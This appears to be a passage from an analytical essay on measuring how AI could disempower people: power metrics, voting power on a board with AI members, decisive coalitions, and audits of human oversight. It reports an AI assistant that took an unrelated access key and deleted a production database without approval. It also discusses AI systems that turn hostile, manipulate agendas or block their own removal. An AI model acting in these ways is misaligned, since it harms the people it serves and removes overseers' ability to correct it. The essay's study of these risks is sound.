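Taken literally, these two reversals don't quite cancel. If $P$ stays constant over a long horizon, $L$ is approximately $\eta P + \log_2(1-\gamma_r)$. The second term doesn't depend on human power, but reversing $L$ reverses it too. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, it changes from −6.64 to +6.64. A future with a corrupted agent therefore scores about 13.3 higher than one with the same human power and an uncorrupted agent. Harm after corruption counts for only one ten-thousandth of what it should.

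With a 1% chance of corruption per step, the agent would still reorganise the town, even though a corrupted version of it could then reduce everyone to 1 bit. A designer could correct this by multiplying each step's disempowerment by $1-\gamma_r$, so that $L$ equals $\eta P$ whenever $P$ is constant. The agent would then leave the town alone, which is the purpose of the hedge.

The corrupted hedge includes hostile behaviour in the calculation of what a person can achieve, unlike the worst-case assumption in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version. With this hedge, the agent would avoid building the gates in the table, provided its world model included the possibility of closing them.

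### A limit on long-term decline

An absolute term can also work as a constraint. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI system could assist its current principal, but only through actions that don't lower aggregate human power in the long run. An action is permissible if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[2^{-L(s')}\right] \le \frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1 - \gamma_r},$$

where $s$ is the present state and $s'$ is the state after the action. At $\rho = 1$, the left side is the total disempowerment that the system expects from then on, discounted for time. The right side is what the total would be if $P$ stayed at its present value for ever.

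If $\eta = 1$ and the ten people start with 4 bits each, the constraint requires the discounted average of the sum behind $P$ to be at most 0.625. A permanent common loss raises the average to 5, so the constraint forbids that loss. AI growth leaves the average at exactly 0.625, so it is permitted. AI-dependent power is also permitted, unless the world model includes one of the hedges.

The constraint also permits temporary losses. At a discount factor of 0.99, the AI system could reduce everyone to 1 bit of power for six steps if each person then had 5 bits permanently. Even unlimited power afterwards couldn't make up for more than 13 steps at 1 bit.

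A limit on the aggregate also permits losses to one person if others gain enough. The AI system could permanently reduce one of the ten people from 4 bits to 1 if the other nine each rose to about 6.2. A floor of 2 bits for every person would forbid this, so the aggregate limit doesn't replace individual floors.

Within these limits, the AI system can pursue whatever aim its designers or principal have given it. The constraint is therefore weaker than the full objective in one respect: a constrained agent would choose AI growth over leaving things as they are whenever the extra power helped with its other aim, while an agent that softly maximises $L$ would do so only half the time.

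### Which level should people not fall below?

The constraint uses the present value of $P$, which the AI system recalculates at every step. Suppose the system repeatedly accepts a loss of 0.1 bits per person because it predicts a larger gain later, and the gain never comes. After 30 such losses, everyone has fallen from 4 bits to 1, and the constraint protects only the remaining bit.

A fixed starting point would prevent this drift. Heitzig and Potham also mention a rule that $L$ must never fall below its initial value. After a severe drought, however, it might be impossible to restore $L$ to that value. The designer would then need a second rule, such as choosing the action that brings $L$ closest to it.

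The hedges can make the constraint impossible to satisfy even without a disaster. Suppose the ten people already depend on the AI system for 3 of their 4 bits. The right side is calculated as if they will always have 4 bits, but the left side includes the risk of breakdown. At a breakdown rate of 1% per step, the expected average is 2.8, far above the limit of 0.625. Any action that didn't quickly make people less dependent, including continuing as before, would violate the constraint. A designer could avoid this by including the same breakdown risk on both sides, but the constraint would then allow the existing dependence.

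Floors avoid the problem of a moving baseline, but someone has to set them. A floor of 2 bits, or four outcomes, would let people fall from 16 outcomes to four without any warning. The number also depends on which goals are listed. A choice among four breakfasts would satisfy the floor, so a designer might set separate floors for food, medical care, movement and political influence.

The scores without AI help depend on which AI systems are withdrawn. If two services can each carry all of a town's residents, withdrawing either one leaves everyone with 4 bits, but withdrawing both leaves them with 1 bit. Testing the services one at a time is reasonable only if they're unlikely to fail together, and they might fail together if they share a model or data centre.

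The result also depends on how long after the withdrawal we measure the resident's power. On the first day, she can reach two places. After a month, she might have a bicycle and be able to reach ten, or 3.32 bits. The first-day figure shows how much harm a sudden refusal would do, and the later one shows how long the AI system could use the threat of refusal against her.

### Electricity, medicine and other useful dependence

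A measure that penalised all dependence would lower people's scores for relying on electricity and modern medicine. The problem grows as AI systems take over existing services. If an AI system started running a reliable power grid, everything people do with electricity would count as AI-dependent, even if the grid worked exactly as it had under human operators.

Comparing a person's score without AI help with her score before the AI system arrived is fairer than comparing it with her present score. Suppose ten people in a village without a doctor have 2 bits each. An AI system opens a clinic that raises each of them to 4 bits, and they would return to 2 if it closed. Half of their present bits depend on the AI system, but losing it would leave them no worse off than before it arrived. In the AI-dependent power case, people started with 4 bits of their own and would now have only 1 without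 the AI system. The breakdown hedge separates these cases correctly, since it favours the clinic at any breakdown rate.

But useful technology often replaces older skills and tools, so people who lose it would be worse off than if they had never had it. For example, electricity might raise ten people from 4 bits each to 6 but leave them with 1 during a blackout, because they have thrown out their wood stoves. By the sum behind $P$, the change is worthwhile if blackouts occur less than about 10% of the time. An ordinary grid is far more reliable than that.

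The same grid would fail if the designer assumed a permanent breakdown at a rate of 1% per step, because people would then spend about half of the discounted future without electricity. Assuming a breakdown rate high enough to discourage dependence on an untested AI system would also rule out much ordinary infrastructure. The designer could use observed failure rates for established services and reserve the pessimistic assumption for systems that might deliberately refuse to help. A good record is weaker evidence that such systems will stay reliable, since they could help for years and then suddenly stop.

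The test also favours some ways of helping over others. If an AI system discovers a drug and publishes the recipe, human chemists can make the treatment. If it keeps the recipe secret and makes every dose itself, patients have the same power while the system works but lose the treatment if it stops. The breakdown hedge therefore gives the optimising agent a reason to publish the recipe.

### AI growth before anyone is harmed

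AI growth meets every floor that people met at the start, as long as the AI system's 40 bits concern separate matters. The case resembles what Parfit calls the Divided World, in which two groups don't know that the other exists and one is much better off. Inequality can't have its usual bad effects there, such as putting some people in the power of others, so only someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself can object to it.

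But the separation may not last. An AI system whose 40 bits of engineering capability now affect only distant mines might be able to build gates across people's paths within a month. If it turned hostile, each person would still have 4 bits on the first day, but only 1 a month later. Without a test for hostility, a floor of 2 bits would give no warning until the system had closed the gates, and by then people would face a far more powerful opponent.

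A test that covered the next month would give the lower figure before the AI system had built anything. But to run it, the designer has to estimate what the system could build and how quickly, as well as what it can already do.

Looking further ahead also makes the result less certain. Given enough time, a broadly capable AI system might be able to take away every option a person has, so the score against a hostile system could be close to zero whatever people do now. The designer may learn more by asking how long people could stay above the floor after the system turned against them. Two towns might both eventually fall to 1 bit, but a town that would take a year to fall has far more time to respond than one that would take a day.

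## How could such a shift be noticed in real institutions?

Many ministries and companies record who votes, who signs and whose recommendations people follow, though none tracks power in bits. A voting body is the simplest place to start, because its rules specify exactly how much each vote counts.

### Nine people and an AI system with votes

Suppose nine people sit on a board with one vote each, so a motion needs five votes to pass. A member is pivotal if the motion passes when she votes for it and fails when she votes against it. The Banzhaf measure of her voting power is the share of all combinations of the other members' votes in which she is pivotal. The other eight people can vote in $2^8 = 256$ ways, and she is pivotal only when they split four against four:

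$$\frac{\binom{8}{4}}{256} = \frac{70}{256} \approx 0.273.$$

The board then gives an AI system five votes, so a motion needs 8 of 14. The other members are now eight people and the AI system, and they can vote in 512 ways. She is pivotal when they cast exactly seven votes in favour. If the AI system votes yes, exactly two of the eight people must do the same, which can happen in 28 ways. If it votes no, exactly seven of them must vote yes, which can happen in 8 ways. Her voting power falls to

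$$\frac{28 + 8}{512} \approx 0.070.$$

The AI system is pivotal whenever between three and seven of the nine people vote yes, because the motion then passes only with its support. This happens in $84 + 126 + 126 + 84 + 36 = 456$ of the 512 combinations of their votes, a share of 0.891. With ten votes out of 19, the AI system decides every motion alone and no person is ever pivotal.

| AI votes | Votes needed | Voting power of each person | Voting power of the AI system | Each person's share of human votes |
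|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 0.273 | none | 1/9 |
| 5 | 8 of 14 | 0.070 | 0.891 | 1/9 |
| 8 | 9 of 17 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 1/9 |
| 9 | 10 of 18 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 1/9 |
| 10 | 10 of 19 | 0 | 1 | 1/9 |

A measure that counts only human votes would record only the last column. The Banzhaf measure shows the change because it includes the AI system's votes when calculating each person's score. Comparing people's scores with one another would hide the change, since all nine fall together.

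The measure treats every combination of votes as equally likely. Real boards have factions, so these figures describe the voting rules better than they describe any particular board. The figures also change little at an important threshold. Suppose the nine people want to take the AI system's votes away, which requires an ordinary majority. If it has eight votes, they can do so by all voting together. If it has nine, they are one vote short, though together they can still block any motion. If it has ten, they can no longer block motions either. Across these three cases, each person's voting power changes only from 0.004 to 0.002 to 0.

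The threshold is easier to see if the nine people are scored as a group, an option that Heitzig and Potham mention. If the group's two possible goals are "the motion passes" and "the motion fails", and the AI system is equally likely to vote either way, then at $\zeta = 2$ the group has 1 bit of power when the AI system has eight votes, 0.32 bits when it has nine and −1 bit when it has ten.

### Who can decide without the others?

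*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, starts from groups instead of individuals. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. The central idea is the decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) calls the member of a one-person decisive coalition a dictator. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive.

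Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. A simple count of the minimal coalitions on the board gives the following.

| AI votes | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions of people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 5 | 126 |
| 5 | 93 | 4 (with the AI system) or 8 (without it) | 9 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 (with the AI system) or 9 (without it) | 1 |
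| 9 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column reaches zero exactly when the people lose the ability to vote the AI system out. Coalition size alone is harder to interpret, because a board of three people also has minimal coalitions of two.

The approach works without formal votes. If a bank grants a loan when two officers agree, or when one officer and the AI system agree, an observer can list the minimal coalitions from the bank's procedures. Moon and Boudreaux therefore expect the measures to work for many kinds of decisions. But the procedures show only who is supposed to decide, so an observer also has to check whether people follow them.

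### Removing people, adding AI systems and choosing the options

Moon and Boudreaux identify three pathways by which AI could reduce human agency. In one, human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions, which can make those who remain look more powerful. If the board shrinks from nine people to three, each of the three is pivotal half the time, so average voting power among current members rises from 0.273 to 0.5. A measure has to keep counting the six who left and the decisions that no longer reach the board. If an automated system takes over 60 of the board's 100 yearly decisions, 0.273 is still correct, but only for the other 40.

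In AI enfranchisement, AI systems become members of the groups that decide. The board did this openly, but it can also happen without any change in the rules. Suppose three of nine human members always vote as the same AI system recommends. The minutes would still list nine people with one vote each, but those three votes act as a bloc with a voting power of 0.781, while each of the other six people has 0.156. If five members followed the recommendations, the AI system would decide every outcome.

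The last pathway, AI agenda control, leaves every vote with people, but AI systems influence which options people vote on. Suppose three of the nine people rank three budgets in the order A, B, C, another three rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. In votes between two budgets, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by six votes to three. An AI system that sets the order of the votes can therefore decide which budget wins. To make A win, it puts B against C first, and then A against the winner, B. If people anticipate this and vote with the final round in mind, that order produces C, but the AI system can still make A win by starting with A against C.

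Screening has a similar effect. If an AI system cuts 100 grant applications to three before the board meets, the board's collective choice shrinks from 6.6 bits to 1.6, and its members may never learn what the other 97 proposed.

Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo studied agenda control in a more general setting, where members make proposals one after another while the process is under way. They show that in some familiar kinds of dispute over who gets what, whoever makes the last proposal is "effectively a dictator" under a variety of natural conditions. One such condition is that enough members can make proposals, so spreading proposal rights widely doesn't necessarily prevent this. An AI system that always revised the final draft could hold this position without a vote, and a count of voting power that ignored the agenda would leave out its influence.

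### The end state and its assumptions

In the RAND model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The board reaches this state when the AI system has ten votes. But the same description fits a human dictator, and it fits nine people who must all agree before anything changes, since the only minimal decisive coalition is then all nine. An observer therefore has to report who belongs to the coalition as well as how many such coalitions there are.

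Whether the end state is irreversible depends on more than its mathematical form. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover their agency: the AI systems would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the skills to take over again, and removing AI systems from many connected institutions would be costly and complicated. Only the first reason follows from the coalitions themselves, though the AI systems might agree to give power back. The other two would make recovery harder at any stage, including long before the end state.

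Gafni (2025) provides some mathematical support for the first reason. He studies groups that use their voting rule to decide whether to replace it. A rule is self-maintaining if no alternative could win such a vote. In one of his settings, where voters' preferences are independent and unbiased, only a dictatorship is self-maintaining. For the board, this suggests that a dictatorial AI system would be unusually hard to remove by constitutional means. It also suggests that arrangements short of dictatorship are unstable, which could help people recover power or help an AI system gain more.

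The second reason requires skills to decline and then stay low. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how this could happen. In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of a person's own circumstances. People who learn for themselves also add to the community's general knowledge. An AI system that gives good personal advice weakens their incentive to learn, so the stock of general knowledge shrinks. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, while very accurate agentic AI does more harm than good. The model also shows that the stock of general knowledge could have a tipping point, but not where that point would lie in a real profession.

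Sienicki and Sienicki use a score from 0 to 1 for how much influence people have at a given time, and a separate probability that people will keep or regain meaningful influence once a hazardous process is under way. An end state combines the two. Both measures are useful in the board example, because each person has almost no influence whether the AI system has eight votes or nine, but the people can reverse the arrangement by themselves only if it has eight.

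### Minimum human participation

RAND's report recommends that researchers develop evaluations of how AI systems affect human decision-making, because current evaluations cover capabilities, safety and alignment instead. It recommends that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. It also recommends that organisations track the human membership of decisive coalitions over time and test whether they could restore human decision-making if they needed to.

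A participation rule can give people little protection if it requires only that every decisive coalition include at least one person. The board with nine AI votes satisfies this rule, yet the AI system there needs the support of only one of the nine people, so a motion it favours fails only if all nine oppose it.

A stronger rule would require the support of at least five of the nine people for every motion. With five AI votes, this would raise each person's voting power from 0.070 to 0.152 and lower the AI system's from 0.891 to 0.480. With ten AI votes, the AI system could still block any motion, including one to remove it. Policymakers who want to keep the arrangement reversible would have to bar the AI system from voting on its own removal.

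The reason for tracking changes over time is that people usually delegate in steps, each of which can be sensible on its own. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system has authority over one task or many. In June 2026 he said that he and his colleagues were developing "agency audits", which governments and companies could use to assess how new models affect human decision-making. RAND's model offers a way to organise such evidence, but it is a theoretical result and doesn't establish how far any institution has moved towards the end state.

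### An index of power among human groups

At the 2025 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues presented *The AI Power Disparity Index*, which proposes a regular measure of how AI changes the distribution of power. The measure would cover at least academia, civil society, the technology sector and government.

The index would describe the power of each group over each of the others. For example, to describe a technology company's power over a university, it would record the company's resources, how the company uses them, which of the university's actions it can influence, and how much more likely it can make those actions. It would also record what the company gives up to exert the influence and what the university gives up by complying. Kim and colleagues doubt that a single number could describe a group's total power, because these dimensions may not be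 comparable.

The index doesn't count AI systems as holders of power. Kim and colleagues adopt a definition of power as "a relation among human actors" and explicitly set aside the power of algorithms themselves. They count highly capable AI models among the technology sector's resources, which in effect attributes AI-held power to the companies that have the models.

This works well for One owner, where a person directs the AI system. If a company lost control of its models, the separate entry for means could show that the company could no longer use them, but the index would have nowhere to record the power the models now held. In AI growth, the index could show an increasingly dominant technology sector even though nobody in that sector was in charge.

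The index is still a concept, so there are no values to compare over time. Kim and colleagues have worked on the first of ten steps in a standard handbook for constructing such indices. They recommend choosing the indicators by surveying experts from all the groups anonymously over several rounds, partly so that well-known participants don't dominate. They don't want the index to reach zero, since governments, for example, should arguably have more power than companies over regulation.

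### Does using AI more mean controlling less?

Adoption indicators measure how much work people hand over to AI systems. They are easier to collect than data on voting power, because companies can count tasks, staff and software licences. A public dashboard called *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators for economic, cultural and social systems. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes keeping such indicators, including details of which jobs AI systems can do, as one first step towards slowing human disempowerment. For instance, a count of call-centre workers who have lost their jobs to AI would show where the change was happening.

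Such a count can't show whether people have lost control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed indicators fail to distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. Even if everyone used AI to write all their code, they might still decide what to build. Suppose a programmer could write any of 16 programs alone and can now produce any of 1,024 by using AI for all her code. Her use of AI has risen from 0% to 100%, but her range of choices has also grown, from 4 bits to 10.

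Boudreaux describes something similar in his own work. He can now build apps and simulations he never expected to make. He also writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept its suggestions. The title of *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) suggests that people may choose AI tools because they expect to gain agency. An increase in use would then reflect what people believe about their power, which could be right or wrong.

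Serious loss of control can also occur where people use AI for only a few tasks. The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary from a Christian advocacy outlet, recounts an incident at PocketOS, a software company. An AI assistant ran into a login error, found an access key in an unrelated file and, without approval, deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. PocketOS eventually recovered the database. An adoption indicator would count this assistant the same way as one that had to ask before deleting anything.

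*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews, people's own reports of disempowerment and tests of whether they can predict what a system will do. It also suggests sending people cases they should reject, to check whether they merely rubber-stamp AI decisions.

A fall in override rates doesn't show that people have stopped checking an AI system's recommendations, because the rate also falls when the system improves. Suppose an AI system recommends decisions on 1,000 loans and gets 20 wrong. An officer who catches every mistake overrides 2% of the recommendations. If a better system makes only two mistakes, the same officer overrides 0.2%, although she is just as careful as before. An officer who had stopped reading the files might produce the same fall. A reviewer can distinguish the two by adding 50 files with known errors. The careful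 officer should still find nearly all of them, and the inattentive one will miss most.

Even this test covers only part of human oversight. A commenter on the same post points out that an organisation can identify failures correctly and still respond slowly, or avoid responding because of legal liability. Finding all 50 errors is little use if the officer's manager lets the loans go ahead. An auditor therefore has to follow the planted cases to see whether anyone stops or reverses the decisions, much as the earlier tests of effective control require a request to have an effect.

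The results could also suggest what to change. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, tells CBS News that taking people out of a process worsens oversight and weakens their skills. She recommends "strategic friction", meaning planned steps that require a person to take part. These steps would probably slow the work, and they wouldn't add human control if the person approved everything.

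### What does it mean for Claude to lead a quarter of the research?

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The increase is striking because AI research can produce more capable AI systems. However, an observer would still need to know much more than an adoption indicator like this one provides.

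The percentage of work led by AI systems doesn't show whether people are leading less than before. Suppose people lead all 100 of a laboratory's projects. If AI systems take over 26 of them, the AI share is 26% and people lead fewer projects. If AI systems instead add 35 new projects, the AI share is again about 26%, but people still lead 100. The share would also depend on whether the laboratory counted projects, hours or the importance of the results, because AI systems might lead many small tasks but make few of the decisions that set the direction of the research.

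Anthropic produced the figure itself, using its own models for the ratings. The figure may still be right, and the company has access to records that outsiders lack. But if Claude's successors rate more generously, or if staff start describing their work differently, the share could rise without any change in who does what. Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a series of 26 tabletop exercises about the effects of advanced AI, wanted governments to be able to evaluate frontier AI systems independently instead of relying on laboratories' own reports. Their recommendation wasn't about Anthropic's figure, but an outside evaluator could rate a sample of the same projects and compare the results.

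Humans also supervise the work that Claude leads. In one laboratory, supervisors might read every research plan, reject the poor ones and redirect projects halfway through. In another, they might approve each plan within a minute because the AI system is usually right. Both could report that AI leads 26% of their research, even though people still belong to every decisive coalition in the first laboratory and do so only formally in the second.

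The share also doesn't show who could reverse a decision. A supervisor may be able to cancel a running project but not undo its effects once other projects depend on it. If Claude also helps choose which projects supervisors consider, the supervisors could be able to veto any of them and still have little influence over the overall direction.

Anthropic could collect evidence on all of this without changing how it calculates the share. It could record how often supervisors reject or alter Claude's plans, plant some flawed plans among them, and list the proposals Claude discarded. It could also ask staff to continue a sample of Claude-led projects without Claude for a month. If they could understand the work and finish it, though more slowly, the company would have gained speed while keeping the ability to take the work back. If they couldn't continue, that part of its research would already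 depend on Claude, whether Claude led 26% of the total or 5%.
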